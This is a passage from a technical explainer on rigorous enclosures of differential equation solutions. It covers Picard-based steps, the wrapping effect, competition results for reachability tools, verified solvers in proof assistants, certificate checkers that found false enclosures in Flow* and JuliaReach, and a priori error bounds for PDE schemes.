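Next, integrate from 0 to t. The integral of r² is z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3, and the other terms contribute at most tJ. Adding the start z and subtracting r leaves

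(P_z f)(t) − r(z, t) ∈ z³t² + z⁴t³/3 + tJ.

For t up to 1/8, tJ lies in [−3/64, 25/512], or about [−0.047, 0.049]. The two powers of t add at most about 0.033. Qian and Platzer bound the total by [−3/64, 21/256], or about [−0.047, 0.082]. This interval lies inside [−0.125, 0.125], so the step is valid for every starting value in [1, 5/4].

The computed remainder is also a tighter bound than the proposed one, because a solution in the tube equals its own image under the operator and so must lie within the smaller range. Repeating the test with [−3/64, 21/256] as the remainder narrows the bound to about [−0.018, 0.064]. The largest true deviation is about 0.036, at z = 5/4 and t = 1/8.

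After one step, the first test puts the solutions in [1.078, 1.528], while the exact range is about [1.143, 1.481]. The enclosure is about a third too wide because the polynomial is so simple.

A failed test does not show that the solution leaves the tube or ceases to exist. If the duration is 1/4, no remainder passes the test with this polynomial, although all the solutions exist until t = 0.8. The solver can try a shorter step or a better polynomial. Immler's solver (Immler 2015, *Tool Presentation*) retries with a shorter step. The JuliaReach tool enlarges the remainder or shortens the step until the test succeeds.

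The remainder can be far smaller in practice. Qian and Platzer report the first step that the C++ library Ariadne computed for the van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two variables. The start set measures 0.3 by 0.1, and the step lasts about 0.02. Both remainders are below 10⁻⁸, so the polynomial describes almost all of the set's movement.

### The wrapping effect

Even if every step is accurate, the sets can grow quickly for a geometric reason. In the system x′ = y, y′ = −x, which describes small swings of an ideal pendulum, every state moves in a circle around the origin, and a square of states rotates without changing size.

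A solver that stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes cannot store a tilted square, so it encloses the square in a larger box. If each step rotates the box, the solver must enclose it again each time, and the box keeps growing. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Turning a square box through an angle α of up to 90° multiplies its side by cos α + sin α. For 45° this factor is √2, so a full turn in eight steps makes the side 16 times as long.

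| Turn per step | Steps in a full turn | Growth in a full turn | Side of 0.1 grows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 16-fold | 1.6 |
| 10° | 36 | 199-fold | 19.9 |
| 1° | 360 | 480-fold | 48 |
| Ever smaller | No limit | Approaches e^(2π), about 535-fold | About 54 |

Shorter steps usually reduce a numerical method's error, but here they make the result worse because the solver adds a new box more often. After two turns in 45° steps, the box is 256 times too wide.

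Interval widths can grow rapidly even when the system is damped. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a filter in which each value is 1.8 times the previous one minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a bounded input. Ordinary simulations settle near 14. In interval arithmetic, the width of the computed interval is 0.1 at step 1, 117 at step 10 and about 2.6 × 10⁶⁷ at step 200. The subtraction keeps the actual values bounded, but subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. The widths therefore follow a recurrence with coefficients 1.8 and +0.9, and grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step.

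### Keeping the sets small

Tool builders limit this growth by storing sets in other shapes, by dividing them, or by using more accurate steps. Most tools combine several of these methods.

| Method | What the solver stores | Cost of a step | Suitable dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boxes | A centre, a matrix of directions and a box in those directions | A matrix factorisation, roughly d³ operations for d variables | Rotation and oscillation, with small start sets |
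| Affine arithmetic and zonotopes | A centre and a list of vectors | Roughly d² operations per vector in a linear system | Linear or nearly linear systems, including large ones |
| Taylor models | A polynomial and a remainder interval for each variable | Polynomial arithmetic, which grows steeply with the number of variables and the degree | Strongly nonlinear systems with few variables |
| Preconditioned Taylor models | Two Taylor models, one for the change of coordinates and one for the current step | The same, plus the change of coordinates | Long runs in which the remainder would wrap |
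| Splitting | Several smaller sets | Each split doubles the work for that set | Few variables, large start sets and strong nonlinearity |
| Validated Runge–Kutta | Any of the sets above, often a zonotope | A few evaluations of f, and bounds on its derivatives | Smooth systems; implicit versions suit very fast and slow processes together |

Turned boxes remove the wrapping in the pendulum example because a rotation changes only the matrix, not the box. Other systems also shear the set, and its edge directions can become almost parallel. Lohner's method therefore computes new perpendicular directions at each step. According to *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015), solvers often keep the main part of the set separate from a second, usually thin part that collects new errors. The CAPD library uses sets of this kind.

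Choosing the directions once takes less computation but gives a worse bound. Revol's comparison uses a number that measures how far the system's natural directions are from perpendicular. If the directions stay fixed, the bound after n steps contains the n-th power of this number. The bound for Lohner's method also contains the number, but not raised to the power n.

Affine arithmetic writes a quantity as a₀ + ε₁a₁ + … + εₖaₖ, where each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The same ε can appear in several quantities, which preserves linear relations between them, so x − x is exactly zero. When the a's are vectors, the formula describes a zonotope, a convex shape with parallel opposite sides. The pendulum's square of side 0.1 has the vectors (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). After an eighth of a turn, they are about (0.035, −0.035) and (0.035, 0.035), which describe the tilted square without enlarging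 it.

Nonlinear operations add new vectors. If x = 1 + 0.1ε, then x² = 1 + 0.2ε + 0.01ε². An affine form cannot contain ε², so the solver replaces the last term with 0.005 + 0.005ε₂, where ε₂ is a new unknown. Rounding also adds vectors. Immler's solver gathers the smallest vectors into a box to keep the list from growing without limit, but this brings back a little wrapping.

A Taylor model can keep the ε² term, so it can describe curved sets that a convex zonotope has to overestimate. However, the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. A polynomial in seven start variables and time has 495 coefficients at degree 4 and 12,870 at degree 8, and a system with seven variables needs seven such polynomials. JuliaReach reduces the number of coefficients by using separate degrees for time and for the start variables.

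The remainder of a plain Taylor model is still an axis-parallel box, so it can wrap. Preconditioning puts the remainder in better coordinates by using two Taylor models. One maps the original start states to local coordinates, and the other describes the flow during the current step in those coordinates. In the van der Pol example, Ariadne writes the start set as x = 1.4 + 0.15z₁ and y = 2.4 + 0.05z₂, with z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1. Qian and Platzer say that practical tools need preconditioning to obtain tight enclosures, and that Ariadne and Flow*, another C++ tool based on Taylor models, both use it.

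Splitting works because nonlinear errors shrink faster than the sets do. Halving the set from x = 1 + 0.1ε to x = 1 + 0.05ε divides the extra error in x² by four, from ±0.005 to ±0.00125. But the number of pieces grows with the number of variables as fast as the number of balls does in the discrepancy method.

Immler's solver, like Tucker's, also reduces sets where the solutions cross a chosen plane. Every solution passes through the plane, so the solver can continue from the region where they cross, which is often smaller than the full set. With both splitting and reduction, Immler's Runge–Kutta solver completed all 13 tests on the Lorenz equations, which used increasingly chaotic initial conditions. Without splitting, it failed on the most chaotic ones, and splitting without reduction did not scale. Because the solutions cross the plane at different times, reduction is better suited to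 proving where the system goes than when it gets there.

Runge–Kutta methods evaluate the rate of change at several points in a step and combine the results. For the cooling tank, Heun's method averages the rates at the start and at the simplest solver's endpoint, which gives an estimate of 9.5125 for y(1). For this equation, the remainder is −0.000125y(s)/6. Using the earlier rough region to bound y(s) gives a y(1) between 9.51229 and 9.51231, a range about 60 times narrower than the earlier enclosure. For a nonlinear f, the remainder also contains first and second derivatives of f, which the solver bounds over the rough region.

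Immler tried three limits on the error per step on one Lorenz problem, and the middle one was fastest. That limit, 2 × 10⁻⁴, took 67 seconds. The strictest, 10⁻⁵, took 194 seconds because it forced many small steps. The loosest, 2 × 10⁻², took 286 seconds because larger errors produced larger sets, which the solver then had to split.

None of these methods guarantees a useful answer. Zhang and Yap note that existing validated solvers give correct bounds if they finish, but their designers seldom prove that they will, and users cannot choose in advance how closely the bounds will fit the final set. Zhang and Yap's algorithm covers the final set with boxes that extend beyond it by at most a chosen ε. It always finishes if every solution exists for the whole period, but a small ε can require very many boxes.

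### What the 2026 competition shows

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a yearly friendly competition for these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six tools in the nonlinear category, with a table of computing times in seconds. The six include Ariadne, JuliaReach, CORA (a MATLAB toolbox that uses zonotopes among other sets) and DynIbex (which combines affine arithmetic with Runge–Kutta methods). Flow* and CAPD did not take part.

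| Problem | State variables | Period covered | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson chemical reaction, hardest case | 3 | 40 time units | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 200 minutes | No result | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Coupled van der Pol oscillators | 5 | 7 time units | No result | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, largest start set | 7 | 20 time units | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
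| Car following a planned path | 10 | The whole path | No result | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus algebraic equations | 5 seconds | No result | 299 | No result | No result |

No nonlinear problem had more than 15 state variables. Difficulty depended on the size of the start set as well as the number of variables. In the enzyme model, the organisers let each variable start within 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 of a central value. From the smallest set to the largest, Ariadne's running time rose from 24 to 299 seconds and DynIbex's from 12 to 1,820 seconds. DynIbex divided the largest set into 64 pieces. For that set, the final enclosure of one variable was 0.031 wide in JuliaReach and 2.07 wide in DynIbex.

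The tools were not always timed on proving the same claim. In the car problem, the disturbances may change at any moment, but JuliaReach treated them as unknown constants because it does not support varying ones. Its result would not cover a gust that changes direction halfway along the path. For the coupled oscillators, DynIbex relied on a partial worst-case analysis, and CORA's developers split the start set into 13 pieces and added two artificial surfaces by hand to keep the sets from growing too large. JuliaReach was the fastest of the four on most problems, but Qian and Platzer's checker rejected every record they extracted from it.

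An invariant can also make the long computation unnecessary. In the Robertson problem, the three concentrations always add up to 1, and the organisers asked for an enclosure of this sum with a width below 10⁻⁵ at the end. JuliaReach took 320,181 steps in the hardest case. KeYmaera X proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum never changes, because the three rates of change add up to zero. Bounding the individual concentrations still requires an enclosure.

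Tools can handle far larger systems when the dynamics are linear, because a linear step maps a zonotope exactly, apart from rounding. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a heated block divided into a mesh, with one temperature variable per mesh point. CORA handled 125,000 variables over 40 time units in 1,193 seconds. The report gives no time for either participating tool on the version with a million variables. The organisers also generated random systems that the developers had not seen, because most users cannot tune a tool as its developers can. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, while JuliaReach solved none with more than 100 variables.

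The heated block also shows that a tight enclosure of the ODE solution can be far from the solution of the original problem. The peak temperature at the block's centre is 0.0297 on a mesh with 10 points along each side and 0.0101 on one with 100. An enclosure for the coarse mesh could be correct to ten digits and still be almost three times too high for the fine one. The enclosure only bounds the solution of the mesh's ODEs, so the difference between that solution and the solution of the heat equation requires a separate bound.

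## Getting the ODE bounds checked by a proof assistant

An enclosure from a validated solver is only as reliable as the solver's code, which is long and intricate. There are two ways to avoid having to trust that code. One is to prove the solver correct once, so that every enclosure it returns is right. The other is to leave the solver unverified but have it produce a certificate for each run, which a verified checker then tests.

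A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. If it finds some, anyone can confirm them by substitution, but if it reports that none exist, the user has nothing to substitute. Qian and Platzer consider it infeasible to make the best SAT solvers both fast and verified. Developers have instead settled on certificates, so a solver now has to output a proof whenever it reports that no such values exist. For example, suppose the formula requires "a or b", "not a" and "not b". The proof is that the first two together give b, which contradicts "not b". Real proofs are far longer, but a verified checker can check them mechanically.

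Certificates for differential equations took longer to develop than those for SAT. A SAT formula is finite, but an enclosure must hold for infinitely many start states and times, and a program computes it with rounded numbers. It was also unclear which logic could express a proof that an enclosure is correct. Verified solvers therefore came before certificate checkers. Qian and Platzer published a checker for enclosures of ODE solutions in November 2026, and as far as they know it is the first.

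### A solver with a proof of correctness

In *Numerical Analysis of Ordinary Differential Equations in Isabelle/HOL*, Immler and Hölzl proved the standard theorem that an ODE with a given starting state has exactly one solution. They also analysed the errors of methods that advance one step at a time, including Euler's method, which holds the rate of change constant during each step.

Immler later built a solver that works for any number of variables. Its proof has about 45,000 lines, while Tucker's unverified solver has 3,800 lines of C++ and uses an interval library of about 8,900 lines. At least 12,000 lines of the proof cover mathematics that a textbook would treat as background, such as the fact that solutions depend continuously on where they start. Affine arithmetic takes 8,500 lines, and the geometry of cutting a zonotope with a plane takes 5,000. Only 3,000 lines concern the Lorenz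 equations, so other projects can reuse the rest.

Every operation in the solver obeys one rule: if the exact inputs lie in the given sets, the exact result lies in the set that the operation returns. A full step takes a set X and returns two sets, C and Y, with this guarantee:

> Every solution that starts in X reaches Y, and it stays in C until then.

The set C covers the moments between steps. To compute it, the solver evaluates its Runge–Kutta formula twice, once for the end of the step and once with the whole range of times [0, h] in place of h. The formula is

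x + h[(1 − 1/(2p)) f(x) + (1/(2p)) f(x + hp f(x))],

plus an error term that contains h³. With p = 1 it is Heun's method. The solver bounds the error term over the rough region that it gets from the Picard test.

The guarantee holds however the solver chooses the step length and decides when to split a set, because the proof requires only that the routines making these choices return some value. A poor choice can make the run slow or the enclosure wide, but it cannot make the enclosure false, so a developer can tune these routines without changing the proof. The current version of the solver cut the processor time for enclosing the Lorenz attractor from about 7,000 hours to about 3 hours, mostly by splitting sets less often and stopping at fewer intermediate planes.

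### What the solver certified about the Lorenz equations

Solutions of the Lorenz equations repeatedly cross the plane z = 27, and the Poincaré map takes each crossing point to the next. Tucker divided a region N of this plane into small rectangles and used a program to compute an enclosure of the next crossings for solutions starting in each rectangle. All the enclosures lay inside N, so a solution that starts in N returns to it forever, even though each computation covers only one loop. The same method could turn bounded-time enclosures into a safety proof that holds for all future time for any machine that repeats a cycle.

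To prove chaos, Tucker also had to show that neighbouring solutions separate. Each rectangle has a range of directions, called a cone, and a stretching factor. The program checked that a small displacement in the cone returns within the cone of the rectangle it lands in, and that its length is multiplied by at least that factor. The factor is below one in some places, because a single loop can shrink distances in every direction, but greater stretching in other loops makes up for this. Following displacements requires the derivatives of the solution with respect to the starting state, which adds nine equations to the original three.

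Immler started from the output file of Tucker's program, merged its 7,258 lines into 400 entries, and loosened some of the bounds to allow for small differences between the two solvers. The proof works with any region and cones that pass the checks, so it does not depend on how the file was produced. The verified solver confirmed all 400 entries in 6 hours and 33 minutes on 22 cores, using almost 132 hours of processor time. Tucker's program took 30 hours and 24 minutes on a different machine. Immler considers the difference, a factor of less than five, reasonable for verified code.

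Three parts of Tucker's argument stayed outside the formal proof:

- **The flow near the origin.** The origin is a resting point, and some solutions approach it forever without arriving, so a solver that works in steps would never finish. Tucker's program stops in a cube of side 0.2 around the origin, where formulas derived by hand take over. Immler's proof assumes their result: solutions that enter the cube through a certain thin strip leave it through one of two given boxes, with bounds on their directions. Proving this would mean formalising more than 24 pages of Tucker's article.
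- **The amount of stretching.** Immler checked with an unverified computation that the stretching factors are large enough for the rest of the argument.
- **The conclusion that the attractor is chaotic.** This part reduces the motion on the plane to a map on an interval. It needs a formal theory of differentiable manifolds, among other things.

Isabelle has therefore checked that, if the assumption about the cube is true, solutions from N return to N and the cones and stretching factors are correct.

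### Solvers extracted from proofs in Rocq

Park and Thies (2024), in *A Coq Formalization of Taylor Models and Power Series*, instead wrote a proof that shows how to compute the solution, and the proof assistant extracted a program from it. The program represents each real number by a procedure that computes it to any requested accuracy, so rounding errors do not build up from step to step. Users can make the error as small as they like, which Immler's theorem does not guarantee.

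The solver writes the solution as a power series around the current point. For y′ = p(y) with y(0) = 0, Park and Thies proved that the n-th coefficient of the series is at most (d²‖p‖)ⁿ in size, where d is the degree of p and ‖p‖ is its largest coefficient in absolute value. This bound gives a step over which the series is guaranteed to converge. For y′ = 1 + y², whose solution is tan t, the first step is 1/8, although the solution exists until t = π/2, or about 1.57. The solver can become more accurate by adding terms to the series, without taking shorter steps as a Runge–Kutta solver must.

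The 2024 solver handles only one variable, so it cannot handle even the braking car, which has both position and speed. Its theorems also assume that a solution exists. Mathematicians know this is true for short times, but Park and Thies had not yet formalised it. A later solver by Thies, presented in ACM SIGPLAN's *CPP '26*, handles systems with several variables. It includes a proof that the series converges, an explicit bound on the omitted terms, and a faster variant based on interval arithmetic.

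Most of the effort in such projects goes into the mathematics behind a program. In *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025) needed 195 lines to verify bisection, which finds a root by repeatedly halving an interval. Verifying fixed-point iteration, which applies a function repeatedly, took 1,111 lines, plus 4,754 lines of new library material on derivatives, Taylor's theorem and vector calculus.

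AI may be reducing the effort this work takes. *Fyan* (2026) describes a system in which people and AI write formal proofs together. The system has produced a 9,355-line Lean library on numerical methods for ODEs, including error bounds for the θ-methods, a family that contains Euler's method and the trapezoidal rule. Three of the library's 20 parts already need adapting to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, so a project that relies on such a library also has to maintain it. The library would support a proof about a solver, but someone would still have to write the solver.

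### What a certificate for one run contains

*Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems* proposes computing a whole trajectory numerically, then certifying short pieces of it and joining the results. The pieces can be certified independently, so only the numerical computation has to run in order. Qian and Platzer also certify a run after it has finished, and their certificates hold for whole sets of initial states.

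Their certificate is a record of the run, with an entry for each time step. The entry contains two Taylor models and the sets on which they apply. Ariadne's first step for the van der Pol oscillator shows what the parts look like:

| Part | Purpose | In the van der Pol example |
|---|---|---|
| Start set E | Contains every state in which the step may begin | x from 1.25 to 1.55, y from 2.35 to 2.45 |
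| Scaling map A | Turns local coordinates into states | x = 1.4 + 0.15z₁, y = 2.4 + 0.05z₂ |
| Right Taylor model V, on a set B | Connects the original parameters with the local coordinates | Almost the identity, with remainders of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Left Taylor model U, on a set D | Describes the motion during the step | Two polynomials in z₁, z₂ and time, with remainders below 10⁻⁸ |

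Solvers based on Taylor models compute most of this anyway, so exporting it requires little extra work from them. The checker then has to confirm five things:

1. The start set of the first step contains all of X.
2. In every step, V and A together cover the start set, and the values of V lie in D.
3. In every step, the Picard operator maps the tube around U into itself, with some room to spare.
4. Every state in which a step can end lies in the start set of the next step.
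5. All the tubes lie inside the safe set S.

The fourth condition links the steps by requiring each one to start from a set that contains the end of the previous tube. Suppose x′ = x², the starts lie between 1 and 5/4, and the tube consists of all values within 1/8 of the polynomial z + z²t. After 1/8 of a time unit, the tube ends in [1, 1.571], so the next start set must contain this interval. The exact solutions end in the narrower range [1.143, 1.481]. If the record gave [1.14, 1.49] as the next start set, that set would contain every exact solution at that time, but the checker would still reject the record because it can compare only the sets listed there.

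The fifth condition makes the result readable. A record can run to hundreds of megabytes, and nobody could tell what it proves by looking at it, so the user supplies the safety condition separately. For the van der Pol oscillator, the safety condition is that y stays below 2.75 for 7 time units.

### Turning the Picard test into a formal proof

Qian and Platzer express the claim in differential dynamic logic, whose rules do not include Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Their completeness theorem shows that the whole enclosure can still be proved in the logic if every step passes the Picard test with some margin and the steps join up. A program can generate the proof.

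The proof relies on a rule called Enc, which lets us prove that a quantity e stays positive by showing that e is nonnegative at the start and that it is positive for as long as it stays nonnegative. For a tube, this means we may assume the solution is still in the tube while proving that it is strictly inside.

An example is the same step for x′ = x², where the tube consists of all values within 1/8 of r = z + z²t.

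- While the solution x is in the tube, its rate of change x² differs from r² by an amount in J = [−3/8, 25/64].
- Let S = z + z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3. This polynomial starts at z and changes at the rate r².
- The difference x − S starts at zero and changes at a rate in J. The rule for differential invariants therefore shows that x − S lies in tJ.
- Adding S − r shows that x − r lies in [−3/64, 21/256], which is strictly inside [−1/8, 1/8].

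The rule Enc implies that the solution never leaves the tube. The proof uses only polynomials and their derivatives, so a proof assistant can check every line.

The theorem's margin requirement excludes little in practice, because solvers already leave a small margin when they round their bounds outward. It does exclude enclosures that contain the solution but fail the Picard test. In those cases, the safety claim may have a different proof. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) proves a completeness theorem for the robust safety of systems with polynomial equations over a bounded time, using polynomial invariants.

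### Eight records accepted and nine rejected

Qian and Platzer built two checkers. One runs in KeYmaera X and generates a proof in differential dynamic logic for each record, which the small kernel then checks. The other is a Lean program with a theorem that a safety formula is valid if the program accepts a record for it. Lean's kernel checked this theorem once, so checking a record only requires running the compiled program.

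Qian and Platzer used GPT Astra, an AI model, to help write the checkers. This matters less for the Lean version, because the theorem about the program holds regardless of who wrote the program. A reader still has to examine the definitions used in the theorem, including the definition of a valid formula.

They tested the Lean checker on problems from the past ten years of the ARCH competition. At least one tool could solve 8 of the 10 problems they chose, and they extracted 17 records from Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two tools.

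| Problem | Variables | Steps in Ariadne's record | Size (MiB) | Time to check (seconds) | Rejected records from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 372 | 6 | 16 | Flow* |
| Coupled van der Pol oscillators, earlier version | 4 | 1,427 | 229 | 399 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Enzyme model, starts within 0.01 | 7 | 217 | 16 | 31 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Enzyme model, starts within 0.05 | 7 | 375 | 77 | 138 | JuliaReach |
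| Enzyme model, starts within 0.1 | 7 | 329 | 163 | 586 | Flow*, JuliaReach |
| Robertson reaction, easiest case | 3 | 10,001 | 61 | 103 | JuliaReach |
| Robertson reaction, middle case | 3 | 66,147 | 421 | 759 | – |
| Robertson reaction, hardest case | 3 | 134,888 | 767 | 1,833 | – |

The longest record took about 31 minutes to check, or 14 milliseconds per step. A step of the hardest enzyme problem took 1.8 seconds, over a hundred times as long, because its polynomials have more variables and many more terms. Checking was no faster than solving. The checker needed 586 seconds for that enzyme problem, while Geretti and colleagues recorded 299 seconds for Ariadne in the competition, though on a different machine.

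The KeYmaera X version was far slower. It took 459 to 528 seconds to verify the first ten steps of each Robertson record, and at that rate the longest record would take about 80 days. On most of the other problems, it could not finish even one step in a reasonable time. KeYmaera X relies on external arithmetic programs that use general methods for formulas about real numbers, whereas the Lean program uses floating-point arithmetic with verified error bounds.

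KeYmaera X is still the better tool for the Robertson claim itself, because it can use an invariant to prove, without any record, that the sum of the concentrations never changes.

### What a rejection means

A rejection by the Lean checker does not prove that the enclosure is wrong. The theorem about the checker applies only when it accepts a record, and there is no corresponding theorem for rejections.

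The checker would reject some correct records. One example, for x′ = x² with starts between 1 and 5/4, uses the polynomial z + z²t again, but with a step of 1/4 and a remainder of [−0.2, 0.2]. The exact solutions differ from the polynomial by at most 0.178, so the enclosure is correct. However, no remainder passes the Picard test for this polynomial and step length.

Eight of the nine rejected records failed the Picard test at the first step. Qian and Platzer accept that the enclosures could in theory be valid for some other reason, but they know of no argument that would show it. A bug in the program that extracts the records could also cause a rejection. The rejections alone show only that these records do not prove the safety claims.

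### False enclosures on x′ = x²

The rejections led Qian and Platzer to examine the two tools' implementations, where they found problems that can produce false enclosures. They demonstrated this with separate runs on x′ = x², whose exact solution is known. These runs used the original software and no extracted records, so an extraction error cannot explain the results.

For Flow*, the starting values ranged from 7/8 to 9/8, and the run was a single step of 1/1024. Flow* gave an upper bound of about 1.12623719 for the whole step. The solution that starts at 9/8 reaches about 1.12623732 just before the step ends, which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ above the bound. Qian and Platzer then gave Flow* a safety limit between these two values, about 1.12623727. Flow* reported SAFE, although the solution exceeds the limit.

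JuliaReach's integration routine, called directly with x = 1 at the start and an end time of 1/8, took five steps without a warning and returned an interval from about 1.14285534 to 1.14285536. The exact value is 8/7, or about 1.14285714, so the interval misses it by about 1.8 millionths, or about 76 times the interval's width. A user would have taken the narrow interval as a sign of high accuracy.

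These errors are tiny, and no engineer would design a tank or a car with a margin of a ten-millionth. Qian and Platzer also chose the safety limit for Flow* so that it would fall in the gap. But a proof has to assume that the enclosure contains the solution, and here it doesn't. Adding a small safety margin to every result would not repair the proof, because nothing limits how large an error the same bug could cause on another problem.

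### Choosing between a verified solver and certificates

A verified solver is the better choice for work that existing certificates do not cover. The Lorenz computation needed derivatives and the points where solutions cross a plane, and Qian and Platzer's format records neither. But a verified solver's correctness proof covers only that program. A developer who replaces affine arithmetic with Taylor models, for example, has to prove the new parts correct, while unverified tools keep getting faster. With certificates, Ariadne's developers could rewrite their solver completely and keep the same checker, as long as the new version could write the records the checker needs.

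Certificates are also better when one person computes the enclosure and another relies on it. If a contractor or an AI sends a plan with a record, the recipient can run the checker without trusting the sender. If the sender only reports that a verified solver approved the plan, the recipient cannot tell whether the solver ran on that plan without repeating the computation.

The Lorenz proof combines the two approaches. Tucker's file acts as a very short certificate, since it lists where solutions cross the plane but omits the paths between crossings. Immler's solver had to recompute those paths, so checking 400 entries took 132 hours of processor time. Storing every step makes a record much larger, but the checker then doesn't have to find the enclosures itself.

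Each approach leaves something unproved. Immler's theorem applies if the solver returns a result, but it does not guarantee that the solver will finish or that the result will be narrow enough to settle a safety claim. An accepted certificate proves the claim for one run, and a bug in Ariadne could still affect the next. If a certificate is rejected, the engineer does not know whether the cause is the solver, the extraction program or a record that is true but fails the test. The sensible response is to try again with shorter steps or another tool, and to treat the plan as unproven until a record passes.

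The certificate format is also limited to polynomial equations with rational coefficients and to tools that use Taylor models. Qian and Platzer hope to extend it to the zonotopes of CORA and the Runge–Kutta methods of DynIbex. Both the certificates and Immler's solver can handle an unknown constant, such as a car's exact braking rate, by treating it as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero. Neither covers a disturbance that varies freely during the plan, such as a room temperature that changes unpredictably between 15 and 20 °C.

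## PDE solvers whose error is bounded before they run

A safety claim about a PDE, such as the heat equation for the heated block, needs a bound on the error that the mesh introduces. An a priori bound is a theorem that limits this error in advance for every run of a method, given the mesh spacing and certain facts about the exact solution. Establishing those facts is usually the hard part.

### Consistency, stability and convergence

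Take a metre-long rod whose ends stay at 0 °C while heaters warm the rest until the temperature u(x) settles. In suitable units −u″ = f, where f(x) is the heating at x. A finite difference scheme keeps only the temperatures uᵢ at grid points a distance h apart, and replaces the second derivative with a difference:

(−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)/h² = fᵢ

Three properties of such a scheme matter:

- Consistency. If we put the exact solution into the scheme, the two sides differ by an amount that shrinks to zero with h. This amount is the truncation error. For the rod, Taylor's theorem bounds it by h²M/12, where M is the largest size of the fourth derivative of u.
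- Stability. There is a constant K, the same for every h, such that changing the right-hand side by at most δ changes the computed solution by at most Kδ. For the rod, K is 1/8.
- Convergence. The computed values approach the exact ones as h shrinks.

Consistency and stability together give convergence in one step. The computed solution satisfies the scheme with fᵢ on the right, and the exact solution satisfies it with fᵢ plus the truncation error. Because the scheme is linear, the difference between the two solutions satisfies it with only the truncation error on the right, so stability gives

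error ≤ K × truncation error ≤ h²M/96.

Suppose the exact temperature is 50 sin(πx), peaking at 50 °C in the middle. Then M = 50π⁴, about 4,870, and ten intervals give an error bound of 0.51 °C. The actual error is 0.41 °C. A proof can use this bound as a premise because it is a specific number that holds at every grid point, whether or not anyone has run the program.

### The Lax equivalence theorem in Coq

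The Lax equivalence theorem states that, for a wide class of linear problems, a consistent scheme converges if and only if it is stable. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (Tekriwal, Duraisamy and Jeannin, 2021) proves in Coq that consistency and stability imply convergence, which is the direction users need. The proof covers problems of the form Au = f, where A is a linear operator between complete normed spaces, and uses the same inequality as the rod example.

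For a certificate, the inequality is more useful than the theorem's conclusion, because the conclusion describes only the limit as h goes to zero and doesn't bound the error on the particular grid used in a simulation.

Tekriwal and colleagues applied the theorem to u″ = 1 with both ends at zero. This is one of the easiest tests because the solution is a parabola, so its fourth derivative is zero and the scheme has no discretisation error. Proving stability took more work because they had to bound the eigenvalues of the inverse of the scheme's matrix. Their framework also covers other symmetric matrices with three non-zero diagonals.

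Their consistency theorem is that for every x there are numbers γ and G such that the truncation error at x is at most G Δx² for all steps below γ. The values of γ and G are not given, and both can vary with x. If γ could shrink to zero along the rod, no single grid would be fine enough to guarantee the bound at every point.

### A verified program for a vibrating string

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, met the same difficulty ten years earlier while verifying their C program for the wave equation. They found that mathematicians writing pen-and-paper proofs switch between constants that depend on the position and constants that do not, often without noticing. Their own proof requires constants that hold at every position.

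The program computes the motion of an ideal string tied at both ends. The displacement p(x, t) satisfies

∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x²,

where c is the speed of the waves. If pᵢᵏ is the displacement at grid point i after k time steps, the program computes

pᵢᵏ⁺¹ = 2pᵢᵏ − pᵢᵏ⁻¹ + a(pᵢ₊₁ᵏ − 2pᵢᵏ + pᵢ₋₁ᵏ), with a = (cΔt/Δx)².

This is the three-point scheme, so called because it uses three neighbouring points of the string.

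The steps must satisfy the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition, cΔt/Δx ≤ 1 − ξ for some fixed ξ between 0 and 1. In one time step, the formula passes information only between adjacent grid points, so a wave must not travel more than one cell per step. If it travels 1.1 cells, an error that alternates in sign from point to point grows about 2.4-fold every step. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, typical of rounding, would exceed the height of the wave within 45 steps, although the scheme would still be consistent.

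Nobody had formalised the Lax theorem at the time, so Boldo and colleagues proved stability and convergence for this scheme alone. They defined a discrete version of the string's energy, which stays constant if no outside force acts. The CFL condition prevents this energy from being negative, and a bound on the energy limits how fast the computed string can move. The discretisation error obeys the same scheme, with the truncation error in place of an outside force, so the truncation error limits how fast it can grow. The discretisation error is therefore of order Δx² + Δt². They recommended formalising the Lax theorem, because their argument would have to be redone for every new equation.

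Rounding needed a separate proof. A simple analysis lets the error double at each step, which would reduce the output to noise after about 50 steps. In fact the errors largely cancel. Boldo and colleagues followed the effect of a single rounding error through the scheme and found that after k steps its effects on all the grid points add up to k + 1 times the original error. None of these effects is negative, so the rounding error at any point is at most

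78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2).

After 2,000 steps the bound is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. The program's specification allows at most 7,598,581 steps, where the bound reaches one half.

Adding the two parts gives the total error:

total error ≤ C_e(Δx² + Δt²) + C_Δ/Δt².

The first term falls as the steps shrink and the second rises, so the finest grid does not give the best guarantee.

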